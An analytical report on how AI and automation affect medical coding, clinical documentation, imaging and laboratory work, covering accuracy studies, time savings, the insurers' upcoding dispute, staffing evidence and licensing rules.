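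Coding time varies with the record. Coders in Scotland's health service spend 7 to 8 minutes on a typical case, according to *Automated clinical coding*, while certified coders in Taiwan average 22 minutes per hospital stay.

In this invented example, a 68-year-old woman went to the emergency department after slipping on a wet kitchen floor at home and landing on her left hand. An X-ray showed a Colles fracture, a break near the wrist, and the physician applied a splint. She has osteoporosis and type 2 diabetes, takes metformin tablets, and had her appendix out in 1990. The physician checked her blood sugar and told her to continue the metformin.

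| In the record | Diagnosis code | What the coder has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Colles fracture, left wrist | S52.532A | The physician didn't write whether the fracture was open or closed, so the guidelines say to code it as closed |
| Slipped on a wet floor | W01.0XXA | This code comes from a separate index of external causes |
| Kitchen at home | Y92.000 | Kitchens in houses and apartments have different codes, and the physician didn't specify which it was |
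| Type 2 diabetes | E11.9 | It counts because the physician dealt with it at this visit |
| Metformin | Z79.84 | Long-term use of diabetes tablets has its own code |
| Appendix removed in 1990 | None | It had no effect on this visit |
| Osteoporosis | Depends on the physician's answer | Did weak bone cause the fracture? |

The coder needs to query the physician about the last row. Under the guidelines, if a patient with known osteoporosis breaks a bone in a fall that wouldn't normally break a healthy one, the coder should use an osteoporosis fracture code, here M80.032A, instead of the injury code. Whether this fall would have broken a healthy wrist is a medical question, so the coder can't answer it from the code book. If the physician says it would have, the injury code stands and the coder adds M81.0 for the osteoporosis.

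Other choices depend on the employer. US rules don't require every hospital to report how and where an injury happened, so one coding department might include the codes for the fall and the kitchen while another leaves them out. The X-ray also needs a procedure code.

Software can draft such queries. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) tested a system that asks for missing details before it assigns codes. Coding improved for notes that only implied the relevant context, but a simulated physician with descriptions of the correct codes answered the questions. A real physician may take a day to reply, or may reply as vaguely as in the original note.

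### What counts as a correct code

Researchers usually score coding software with F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned codes that are correct) and recall (the share of correct codes that the software found). Suppose the physician confirms that the fall would have broken a healthy wrist, so the answer key has six codes. If the software assigns three of them and an incorrect one for the missing appendix, its precision is 3/4, its recall is 3/6, and its F1 is 0.6.

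A stricter test counts a record as correct only if the whole set of codes matches. The software would score zero on the wrist record, although it got the fracture right. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) applies this test to hospital discharge summaries and reports low scores. An exact match would let a hospital skip the coder's check, but software that fails the test might still save the coder time.

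Both measures depend on a correct answer key, but coders often disagree. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) compared the work of two teams that had coded the same 110 visits. Of all the codes either team assigned, only 73% were common to both. After professional auditors removed the codes the notes couldn't support, agreement rose only to 77%.

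In one case, the teams shared no codes. Both coded a patient's constipation, but one used a more specific code. One team also added a code for vaccination status, while the other added one for the patient's quadriplegia. An auditor judged all four codes defensible, yet software that matched one team's codes exactly would score zero against the other's. If one team's codes served as the answer key for all 110 visits, the other team's F1 would be between 0.73 and 0.84, which is a fairer target for software than a perfect score of 1.

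Hospitals also care whether the insurer accepts the claim. Insurers check most claims against payment rules without reading the patient's record, so they can pay a claim with a wrong code or refuse one whose codes are all correct. Leaving out the metformin code would probably not change the payment for the wrist visit. *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* therefore compared AI and manual coding by the payment group each produced. A high rate of accepted claims shows that the software satisfies payment rules, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than an audit of the records. This difference matters most for autonomous coding, in which software sends some claims onward without a person reading each record.

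### From early software to AI agents

Early coding software was fast but made many errors. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-matching system that assigned 160,000 codes over 16 months in 2017 and 2018. It worked about 100 times as fast as manual coding, with an F1 score of around 0.61. In UK studies, human coders averaged about 83% accuracy, with results from 50% to 98%.

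General-purpose language models did poorly at assigning codes at first. In 2024, Ali Soroush and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, published *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*. They collected more than 27,000 codes from a year of routine care and asked each model to produce the code from its description, according to Mount Sinai. GPT-4 did best, but it produced the exact code for only 33.9% of ICD-10-CM descriptions and 49.8% of CPT descriptions, according to Healthcare IT News' *LLMs are not ready to automate clinical coding, says Mount Sinai study*.

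Soroush's test measured whether the models had memorized the codes, which human coders can look up instead. The researchers cautioned that the task was artificial and that models might do even worse on real records, SciTechDaily reports. Models can do better when given a reference. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025) had a search engine supply candidate codes, and 28 of 33 models then reached an F1 above 0.8. But their task was also easier in other ways, because it used short phrases instead of full records and a much smaller set of codes for primary care.

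Extra training also helps. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), it raised a model's F1 for exact diagnosis codes from 0.18 to 0.70. The model was trained and tested on artificial notes, which may be tidier than physicians' notes, so the result doesn't show that it would do as well in a hospital.

Real records remain difficult for AI to code. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) introduced CodeSeeker, a system in which several AI agents follow the steps that the guidelines set for human coders. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used discharge summaries from one US hospital to compare CodeSeeker with PLM-ICD, an older program trained on past records, and with a single agent that could search the code books in any order. The table gives F1 scores, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the language model in both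 agent systems.

| System | Rare codes | Common codes | Common injury and external-cause codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| CodeSeeker | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with code books | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

No system was best at everything. CodeSeeker did well on rare diagnoses but failed almost completely on records like the wrist fracture, which need several linked codes. The single agent often didn't look for the additional codes these records need. In 83% of the cases where it missed a code for where an injury happened, its searches had not returned that code. It also assigned many codes that it had checked in the official list but that weren't in the answer key. Yock and colleagues attribute these assignments to poor clinical judgment.

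The answer key came from the hospital's coders, who worked from the full record, while the AI systems saw only the discharge summary. Some of the codes the systems "missed" may have been impossible to find there. Newer models have come out since the test.

Telling a model about local coding habits can raise its score without training. Shing and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on four collections of outpatient notes, and its F1 ranged from 0.29 to 0.48. When the prompt described how broadly and specifically the local coders worked, the scores rose to between 0.55 and 0.70. The highest score is close to the level of agreement between the two human teams. The method didn't help with hospital stays, where the score stayed just below 0.5.

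These results support a high exposure score for coding, since software can produce most of the codes for many outpatient visits, but they don't support letting it code whole hospital stays unchecked. The tests also leave out much of what slows coders down, such as finding documents, waiting for answers from physicians and dealing with rejected claims.

### Whether suggested codes save time

*Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, a 2021 study of eight coders, found that software suggestions improved accuracy but saved no time. The median F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.92, while the median time went from 5 minutes 39 seconds to 5 minutes 43 seconds. The four slowest coders all became faster, but three of the four fastest became slower. This could be chance, since people who are unusually fast or slow in one round tend to be closer to average in the next. But checking suggestions may also slow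 down someone who already knows the code.

Chomutare and colleagues had 15 nurses, coders and physicians in Norway and Sweden code 20 discharge summaries about digestive diseases, with and without a tool that suggested five to seven codes. The tool cut the median time by 123 seconds, or 46%, on longer notes, which averaged about 300 words, but made no significant difference to the time on notes about half that length. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on the long notes and from 60% to 70% on the short ones, but both gains could have been due to chance.

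The 46% is the best evidence here that checking suggestions can be faster than coding from scratch, but it comes from a small trial. For each set of notes, one group used the tool and another didn't, so a few slow coders in one group could have affected the result. Everyone also did the long notes first, so they may have been faster anyway by the time they reached the short ones.

The largest trial, reported in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed ten certified coders at a working hospital in Taiwan as they coded 10,688 records over 13 weeks. The coders switched between manual coding and three AI systems from week to week. They worked faster with each system than without AI, and the researchers report that accuracy did not fall.

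It is unclear how much of that speed came from good suggestions. On the trial's records, the best of the three AI models had an F1 of 0.75 and the worst 0.22, yet coders using the worst one were faster than those coding manually. The model that saved the most time scored 0.53. Timing may explain part of this, because the share of records coded with AI rose from 37% in October to 91% in December. Manual coding was therefore concentrated in the early weeks, and the researchers didn't adjust for changes over time. Coders may also have checked less carefully when they had a list of suggestions.

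The software was less accurate on records from a second hospital, where physicians organized their notes differently. The best version scored 0.64 on those records and 0.78 on records from the trial hospital. Coders at the second hospital would have had more errors to correct, so time savings at one hospital may not carry over to another.

### Drafting the clinic note

Ambient documentation software listens to a clinical visit and drafts a note for the physician to review and edit. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) report the first randomized trial of these "AI scribes" in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*. They assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual methods for two months. Time spent on notes fell 9.5% more with Nabla than in the control group. With DAX Copilot, the difference was small enough to be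 due to chance.

Physicians in the Nabla group used the software in only 29.5% of visits. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the group's average time per note fell by 41 seconds and the control group's by 18, so the software accounted for about 23 seconds of the reduction. If all of that came from the visits where physicians used the software, it saved about 78 seconds in each of them. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, an observational study of an emergency department, found a similar saving of 73 seconds.

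A second randomized trial found a larger effect. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, gave 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system access to an AI scribe at different times over 24 weeks. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports that time in notes fell by 21 minutes per eight-hour workday. Work outside normal hours fell by 30 minutes, but when the researchers left out the most extreme 3% of measurements, the reduction shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

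The technology looks much better in simulations. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation time fell by 69% in simulated visits, including time for review and editing. Users can also overestimate the savings. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most physicians reported saving hours each week, but the heaviest users' computer logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day.

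Faster notes have barely increased the number of patients physicians see. Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, had observers time 169 consultations in Singapore. Documentation fell from 5.3 minutes to 4.5, but total time per patient didn't change significantly, and physicians spent more of the visit looking at the patient. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a much larger study comparing over 1,800 users with 6,770 other clinicians. According to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, users saved 13.4 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient time and saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Such a small increase would create almost no extra work for records staff.

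The drafts contain errors that physicians have to catch. Physicians in the Los Angeles trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally," most often missing information or wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety incident. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test of three AI scribes in which a clinician simulating a visit suggested a thumb splint, then changed to a wrist brace, but a note recorded the splint as applied. If nobody corrected such a note after a real visit, a coder could bill for a splint that the patient never received.

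AI notes may also make coding easier. In the Wisconsin project, professional coders helped assess how well 6,110 notes supported the diagnoses on the bill. Notes written with the AI scribe averaged 6.9 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for notes written without it. But clinicians chose when to use the scribe, so they may have used it more for straightforward visits. If the scribe did cause the difference, coders would have fewer queries to send, which would remove some of the work that is hardest to automate.

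The software mainly shifts physicians from writing notes to editing them, but it can replace the whole service provided by people who wrote notes on physicians' behalf. Afshar and Baumann report that after the trial, the number of Wisconsin clinicians using human virtual scribes, who write notes remotely, fell from 250 to 35, and the health system's costs fell by $4.4 million. These figures don't measure how many scribes' jobs were lost, but a drop that large leaves much less work for scribes. Medical transcriptionists face a similar risk when physicians edit AI drafts themselves.

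### When checking takes less time than doing

Whether reviewing the software's drafts saves time depends on how much of the original task the reviewer has to repeat. If a coder takes 8 minutes to code a record by hand and has to redo a quarter of the drafts from scratch, the repeated work averages 2 minutes per record. The software then saves time only if checking a draft takes less than 6 minutes.

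If the coder has to read most of the record and checking takes 5 minutes, the total is 7 minutes, which saves an eighth of the time. If the software shows which sentence supports each code and checking takes 2 minutes, the total is 4 minutes, which saves half. If coders spend 90% of the day on such work, the volume of records would have to grow by 13% in the first case and 82% in the second to keep employment steady. Better evidence for each code could therefore threaten more jobs than a small gain in accuracy would. In the artificial-notes study, the model's F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.63 when it also had to locate the supporting evidence.

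The other way to save time is to check fewer cases. Culture-plate software releases only negative results, where it is very reliable, and sends the rest to a technologist. A coding department could do the same with simple visits, but it would need a reliable way to tell which drafts are correct. This is harder than recognizing a plate with no growth, because a set of codes can look complete and still lack one for something the physician forgot to document.

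Some errors are hard to find however long the reviewer spends. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the notes and the other carried 12, including most or all of the mistakes in translating what the patient had said. A physician who doesn't speak the patient's language would have heard the same wrong translation, so the draft would look correct.

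## What hospitals and laboratories did after automating

Hospitals and laboratories that automate often do more work per employee, but few studies record what happens to the employees. Most figures on remote scanning and autonomous coding come from companies that sell the systems. Researchers know more about electronic records, which hospitals adopted earlier. These raised staffing in some places and lowered it in others. The most disputed result of AI coding so far is its effect on payments to hospitals, which US insurers say has been an extra $942 million.

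### Shorter MRI scans

An MRI scanner builds each image from many measurements, and collecting them takes most of the scan time. Reconstruction software trained on complete scans can produce a usable image from fewer measurements, so the patient spends less time in the machine. In 2023 Patricia Johnson and colleagues at New York University reported that knee scans made this way took roughly half the usual time and that radiologists reached equivalent diagnoses from them.

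Halving the scan time doesn't halve the appointment, because the technologist still has to check the patient for metal, position them and help them out afterward. Suppose a 30-minute appointment has 20 minutes of scanning and 10 minutes of this other work. If faster reconstruction halves the scanning time, the appointment takes 20 minutes. A hospital that used to run its scanner for 12 hours a day can then scan 36 patients instead of 24, or scan the same 24 in 8 hours.

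| Schedule | Patients a day | Staff at the scanner | Staff minutes per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before faster scans | 24 | 1 for 12 hours | 30 |
| Same hours, more patients | 36 | 1 for 12 hours | 20 |
| Same patients, shorter day | 24 | 1 for 8 hours | 20 |
| Same hours, with an assistant who halves the changeover | 48 | 2 for 12 hours | 30 |

In the last row, the hospital uses all the saved labor to see more patients. It has twice as many staff at the scanner as before, and each patient still takes the same amount of staff time, but an assistant now provides half of it.

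Hospitals usually gain more money by using the saved time to scan more patients than by shortening shifts. Sending the technologist home four hours early saves about $180 at the median pay for MRI technologists. If each scan brought in $300, twelve more scans would bring in $3,600. But the hospital can only add scans if physicians refer enough patients and radiologists have time to read the images. If no patients are waiting, the hospital can only save on wages, so the shorter shift looks better.

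Evaluations of faster scanning mostly measure time and image quality, so they don't show how often hospitals choose each schedule. They also don't show that the technologist's job becomes more physical. Software shortens the scan but not the work of getting patients in and out, so with 20-minute appointments that work takes up half of each hour, up from a third.

### One expert for several scanners

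In remote scanning, an experienced technologist at another location sees the scanner's controls on a screen and either advises the person at the machine or operates it directly. Someone on site still prepares and watches the patient. A hospital can use remote scanning to help its own technologist with an unusual examination, such as an MRI scan of the heart. Where the law allows, it can also put a lower-paid assistant in the room and leave the scanning to the remote technologist.

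RadNet, a US chain of imaging centers that owns the maker of one remote scanning system, reported in 2025 that the hours its MRI rooms were closed had fallen by 42% from a year earlier across 64 scanners in New York. If the rooms had closed for lack of qualified staff, remote scanning let the existing technologists do work that would otherwise have waited. But the figure comes from the company itself and has no comparison group, and ordinary hiring could have reopened some of the rooms.

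The effect of remote scanning on jobs depends on who staffs the scanner rooms. For example, a hospital with three scanners and one technologist at each might replace the three technologists with one remote technologist and three assistants who earn half as much. Its wage bill would fall by 17%, from three technologists' salaries to two and a half, but the saving would vanish if assistants earned two-thirds of a technologist's pay. People would still do all the work, and total staff would rise from three to four, so a count of all employees would not show the loss of two technologist jobs.

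If the hospital has to keep a qualified technologist at each scanner, the same arrangement needs four technologists instead of three. The hospital then benefits only through better scans, fewer repeat scans or fewer closed rooms.

### Laboratory lines and merged sites

A laboratory automation line moves labeled blood tubes between machines on a conveyor. It spins the blood, removes the caps, delivers each tube to the right analyzers and stores it afterward. Staff no longer carry racks of tubes between machines and instead load the line, clear jams, maintain the analyzers and handle rejected samples.

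Software can also release results without a person checking each one, a process laboratories call autoverification. It releases a result if the value falls within set limits, fits the patient's earlier results and comes from an analyzer that passed its quality checks. Many analyzers can detect burst blood cells in the tube, which make potassium results unreliable, so the software can hold back the potassium result and release the rest. Technologists then spend their time on the results the software has flagged.

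In a 2021 study, Karissa Culbreath and colleagues compared four microbiology laboratories before and after they installed automated culture lines. They found faster results and higher output per worker. Output per worker can rise, though, because a laboratory processes more specimens or because it employs fewer people. If 40 people handle 4,000 specimens a day and automation raises each person's output by a quarter, the laboratory can handle 5,000 specimens with the same staff or the same 4,000 with 32 people.

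Automated lines are expensive and suit large volumes, so health systems often install one at a central laboratory and send it routine samples from several hospitals. Each hospital keeps a small laboratory for urgent tests. In 2017, England's National Health Service planned to group its hospital laboratories into 29 networks in this way, and expected to save about £200 million.

Merging laboratories can cut staff even if the machines save no labor. Suppose four hospitals each need at least two people in the laboratory at all hours, so eight work overnight. After the merger, each hospital keeps one person for urgent tests and the central laboratory has two, so six work overnight. A before-and-after study would attribute this 25% reduction in night staff to the new automated line, although it came from sharing the night shift. Automation is still partly responsible if the health system merged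 its laboratories in order to afford the line.

The employment totals also don't show where the work went. When laboratories merge, a technician whose local laboratory closes may live too far from the remaining one to take a job there. And the merged system needs couriers and software staff, who don't count as laboratory workers in employment figures.

### How autonomous coding divides the work

Autonomous coding software assigns codes to a record and estimates how likely they are to be right. If the estimate is above a threshold and the claim passes the billing rules, the claim goes to the insurer. Otherwise the record goes into a coder's queue, usually with the software's draft attached. A hospital can set a stricter threshold for some clinics, or hold back every claim above a certain amount.

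Vendors began with outpatient specialties such as radiology, where records are short and the same codes recur. They advertise that more than 90% of records in some of these specialties need no coder. Independent figures on this share are scarce.

Hospital stays are harder to code, and vendors have only recently offered to code them without review. AKASA, which sells billing software to hospitals, launched such a product in October 2026. According to company figures reported in *AKASA Launches Autonomous Mid-Cycle AI for Inpatient Coding and CDI* (Pennic, 2026), the software codes a stay in under 90 seconds, while a person takes 30 to 60 minutes. The company also reports that the software matched or beat expert coders in blinded third-party tests on measures such as the main diagnosis and the payment group.

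Those tests covered kinds of stay that make up 65% to 85% of a hospital's inpatient volume. That range describes only what the testers examined, not the share of stays that now skip the coder. AKASA also reports that its models process about one in ten US hospital discharges. Since the autonomous product had just launched, most of those records presumably went through the company's older tool, which reviews coding before the hospital sends the bill. The time saved may be smaller elsewhere, because coders in Scotland and Taiwan average well under 30 minutes per case.

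Even a reliable figure for the share of records automated would overstate the share of working time saved, because departments automate the easy records first. Suppose a department codes 100 records a day, of which 75 take 6 minutes each and 25 take 20 minutes each, for a total of 950 minutes. If software codes the 75 easy records and coders audit four of them at 10 minutes each, the coders still have 540 minutes of work. Automating 75% of the records has saved 43% of the time, and volume would have to rise by 76% to keep every coder busy.

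The remaining records in the coder's queue now take 20 minutes each, up from an average of 9.5, so a manager who keeps the old target for records per hour will think the coders have got worse.

Hospitals that keep their coders can move them into auditing the software, appealing refused claims and asking physicians for missing details. But hospitals are starting to use software for that work too. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites a survey of 120 health systems, 43% of which had adopted AI to improve clinical documentation. In another survey, 45% used AI to work on denied claims. AKASA's new product looks for missing diagnoses and for questions to ask physicians. Coders who move to querying physicians may therefore face the same software again in a few years.

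Fewer health systems use generative AI for billing than some headlines suggest. Garewal reports that 80% were exploring, piloting or implementing it in 2025, a figure that includes systems only considering it. In a more recent survey, 37% of health systems and 48% of large ones were using it.

A hospital can also profit from the software without cutting any jobs. AKASA points to staff shortages that leave records uncoded for three or four days after the patient goes home. For a hospital with $1 billion in annual revenue, getting paid three days sooner brings forward about $8 million in payments. Finding more diagnoses to bill for may be worth even more.

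### Where the $942 million comes from

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose members are separate U.S. health insurers, published its analysis of hospital coding on September 24, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the association used de-identified claims data from its member companies and estimated that more complex coding added $942 million to their costs.

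The analysis behind that number compared 2024 and 2025 with 2023, according to *AI tools for health generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (2026), The News International's summary of a Reuters story. The share of hospital stays that counted as medically complex rose from 37% to 40%. About $653 million of the added cost came from secondary diagnoses, which are conditions other than the main reason for the stay.

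Secondary diagnoses can change the payment for the same operation. Medicare, for example, has three payment groups for major bowel surgery and assigns each stay to one based on which complications and other illnesses the record lists. Blood loss during surgery often causes some anemia. If the physician documents the anemia and the coder adds it to the claim, the stay can move into a higher-paying group.

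The association checked whether treatment rose along with the diagnoses. More patients at the hospitals it studied had a code for anemia after major bowel surgery, but transfusions did not rise to match. Bot Mutiny quotes Luke Chalker, a senior vice president at the association, who concludes that AI is finding "more billable conditions, not sicker patients." The association adds that a single laboratory value can support such a diagnosis, which makes it easy for software to find.

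An earlier study by the association's data company, Blue Health Intelligence, made a similar argument in March 2026. It covered commercial insurance claims and looked closely at anemia from blood loss in maternity patients. Becker's *Hospital AI billing tools may be driving up healthcare costs by billions* reports that in the 10% of hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, its frequency rose from about 4% to over 12%. The diagnosis added $22 million to the cost of maternity admissions in one year, according to the association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*.

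The March study estimated the cost by comparing spending with what it would have been if the mix of simple and complex cases had stayed at its 2022–23 level. The association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* puts the total at roughly $2.3 billion, including $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. This method counts any real worsening in patients' health as a change in coding.

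The link to AI is the weakest part of both studies because it rests on timing. The March report, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, observes that the shift in coding matches vendors' public announcements and hospitals' answers to surveys about AI. The September analysis notes that more than 60% of hospital systems began using AI coding tools as complex coding grew. Selecting the hospitals with the fastest growth also guarantees a large increase, whatever caused it.

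A stronger study would compare hospitals that bought the software with similar ones that didn't. If complex stays rose from 37% to 41% at hospitals with the software and from 37% to 39% at the others, the software could explain at most two of the four points, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, similarly asked reporters why two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge. In Muoio's *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (2026), Hashmi accepts that some of the difference may be correct coding but thinks a more likely explanation is "technology-enabled upcoding," which means using technology to bill for more serious illness or more complex care than the patient had.

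### What the hospitals answer

The American Hospital Association replied that patients are older and have more complex illnesses, and that AI helps hospitals record those illnesses properly. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses from 2019 to 2024 to sicker patients. Companies that make the tools argue that physicians had left conditions out of their notes for years, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*.

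Aging happens too slowly to explain much of a three-point rise within two years, and it can't explain a tripling of anemia among women giving birth. The argument about missing diagnoses is much better. If hospitals used to leave mild anemia off the claim and software now adds it, diagnoses would rise but transfusions would not, because physicians don't usually transfuse patients with mild anemia. The insurers' test therefore can't distinguish an invented diagnosis from a true one that makes no difference to treatment.

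According to Bot Mutiny, Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, while others don't influence the patient's care but still raise the payment. Diagnoses that only raise the payment reflect a fault in the payment rules as much as in the software. Chalker, too, accepts that several factors contribute to the rise.

The analysis gives good evidence that hospitals are recording more billable illness, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason. It doesn't establish that any particular diagnosis was wrong, and it comes from companies that pay hospital bills.

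The dispute suggests that hospitals buy the software to increase revenue. The $942 million in extra payments works out to $471 million a year from one group of insurers, which is nearly 5% of the roughly $10 billion that all US medical records specialists earn annually. A hospital that buys the software for revenue has less need to cut coders to recover the cost, and it may want to keep experienced ones to defend the new diagnoses when an insurer objects.

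### Who checks the extra diagnoses

Insurers have a strong reason to check more claims. Suppose a reviewer examines eight hospital stays a day, successfully challenges one in ten, and saves $5,000 each time. The reviewer would save the insurer an average of $4,000 a day, while a medical records specialist at median pay earns about $200 a day. At those rates, an insurer could hire many reviewers before it lost money.

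Insurers are also buying software for this work. Hospitals already complain of automated "downcoding," in which an insurer's system lowers the payment category of a claim. *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (Gale, 2026) describes insurers that use AI to automate audits and issue denials. Chalker told CNBC that a qualified clinician reviews every clinical denial at Blue Cross companies. If so, part of the new work goes to nurses and physicians, and a hospital coder who loses work may not qualify for it.

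In its March release, the association proposed to look for upcoding trends in claims data, set expectations for hospitals that use AI, and bring payments closer to the care patients receive. These plans involve little record-by-record checking. A few analysts can search millions of claims for unusual patterns, and if insurers stopped paying extra for mild anemia, nobody would need to check whether the patient had it.

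Some cases will still take longer to check than before. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee notes that ambient documentation software may suggest a diagnosis from a conversation, and that a reviewer can't verify what the patient said after the audio is deleted. The insurer also describes a rise in patients coded with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and says many of them had short stays and little of the usual treatment. A reviewer has to read the whole record to decide whether such a patient had sepsis.

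Each challenge also creates work at the hospital, where someone has to defend the claim or accept the lower payment. Whaley calls this an "administrative arms race," and the worry is that both sides will spend more without improving care. *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, cites an estimate of $266 billion a year in waste from administrative complexity. These disputes could keep coders employed for a while, but the payments at stake also give both sides a reason to automate them. Neither insurers nor hospitals have published figures on how many people they hired to handle the disputes.

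### What electronic records did to staffing

Electronic records are the best precedent for AI in the hospital office, because researchers have had time to compare hospitals that adopted them with hospitals that hadn't yet. The economist Leila Agha found, using Medicare data from 1998 to 2005, that billed charges rose by about 1.3% after hospitals adopted health information technology. No savings had appeared five years after adoption, although vendors and policymakers had expected them.

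David Dranove and colleagues found that the effect of electronic records on hospital costs depended on location. Costs rose at first after hospitals adopted the records. Three years later, costs had fallen at hospitals in areas with plenty of information technology expertise, but elsewhere they were still higher than before after six years. An AI medical coding system that saves labor at a university hospital with its own software team may not do so at a small rural hospital.

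Staffing rose at some facilities and fell at others. Michael Furukawa and colleagues studied California hospitals from 1998 to 2007 and found that registered nurses' hours per patient day rose by 15% to 26% at an intermediate stage of adoption. Susan Lu and colleagues studied nursing homes from 2006 to 2012. After the homes automated clinical work, licensed nurse staffing fell by 5.8% at high-end homes and rose by 7.6% at low-end ones.

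Karen Eggleston and colleagues found that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses, mainly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. These studies concern nurses and care workers, whose jobs consist largely of tasks that a record system or a lifting robot can't finish alone, so the findings are a better guide to technologists than to full-time coders, whose main task the new software performs.

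Critics had earlier suspected hospitals of using electronic records to upcode, or bill Medicare as if patients were sicker than they were. In 2014, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that adopted electronic records with similar hospitals that had not, and found that billing grew at about the same rate in both groups. Looking only at adopters before and after the change would have wrongly attributed that growth to the new systems. AI coding tools may have a different effect because they look for diagnoses to add, but the Blue Cross analysis would need a similar comparison group to show this.

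### Early adopters and unfilled posts

Hospitals that buy a new system first are rarely typical. Large health systems have adopted billing AI faster than the rest, according to the survey figures, and they have more records to spread the cost over and more staff to fix problems. Many are also growing. If a hospital buys coding software because it has just opened two clinics, it may hire more records staff that year, and a careless analyst would conclude that the software created the jobs.

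Job losses may also not appear in hospital payrolls, because many hospitals pay outside firms for coding or transcription and can end those contracts without dismissing any of their own employees. For example, when clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system gave up most of their remote human scribes, the system's own employee count may not have changed.

Staff shortages have the largest effect on what early studies will find. Suppose one hospital has a budget for 20 coders but can fill only 16 posts, so records pile up. It installs software that does a fifth of the work, clears the backlog and cancels the four vacancies. Because it still has 16 coders, a researcher finds no displacement. A second hospital has all 20 posts filled and no backlog, so it waits a few years for the price to fall. It then installs the same software and leaves four posts empty as people retire. Both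 hospitals end up with 16 coders, but only the second appears to have lost any, and its results come years after the first hospital's reassuring ones.

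## Rules on who may do the work

Most rules on imaging and laboratory work specify who may do a task, but few limit how much of it one person may do, so a hospital can often obey them with a smaller staff. The clearest exception in the United States is a daily limit on how many cervical slides one person may screen, though a review with AI counts as only half a slide toward that limit. Medical coding has no comparable rule, and the law doesn't require a qualified person, or any person, to do it.

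### Operating the scanner

State law decides who may take an X-ray in the US. *State Licensure for Medical Imaging and Radiation Therapy Professionals*, from the American Society of Radiologic Technologists, reports that 37 states license radiography and fewer license other kinds of imaging. A hospital in one of those 37 states could buy a machine that positions patients and sets the exposure, but it would generally still need a licensed person to operate the machine.

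Other states leave more to employers. Georgia licenses X-ray equipment but not its operators, who need six hours of radiation safety education, according to Southwestern Community College's *Contact Information for Other States*. Ultrasound is where novices guided by AI have come closest to matching specialists, but only a handful of states license sonographers. In most of the country, no license requirement stops a hospital from having nurses perform simple heart scans.

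Payment rules partly make up for a lack of licensing. Medicare pays imaging centers and physicians' offices for CT and MRI scans only if they are accredited, and accreditation includes standards for staff. The American Society of Radiologic Technologists (ASRT) argues that without licensing, facilities may meet only the minimum standards that payers require.

Many states also have a lower grade of license for limited X-ray operators, who have less training than technologists and may take only certain images, such as those of the chest or limbs. If software made positioning easier, legislators could let these operators take more types of images without abolishing the technologist's license.

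The federal regulation *Quality standards*, published in the eCFR, requires a technologist with a state license or national certification to perform every mammogram. The technologist first needs 40 hours of mammography training, including 25 supervised examinations, and must then perform at least 200 mammograms every two years. The personnel rules set no maximum number of mammograms per technologist. The minimum can favor a smaller staff, since a clinic that does 1,000 mammograms in two years has enough work to keep only five technologists qualified.

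The United Kingdom regulates the role instead of the occupation. Its 2017 regulations on medical radiation define an operator as anyone the employer has entitled to carry out practical parts of an exposure, and they require operators to have adequate training. "Radiographer" is a protected title, but the regulations don't require X-ray operators to hold it, so an employer can train and entitle an assistant. The regulations don't set a number of patients per operator. They also don't cover MRI or ultrasound, which use no ionizing radiation.

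### The user named in a device's clearance

When the FDA authorizes a device, it also reviews who is supposed to use it. In its decision on the Genius system for Pap tests, the FDA states that qualified cytologists and pathologists with further training on the system should interpret the images. A similar requirement limits each supervisor to three of the blood-drawing robots.

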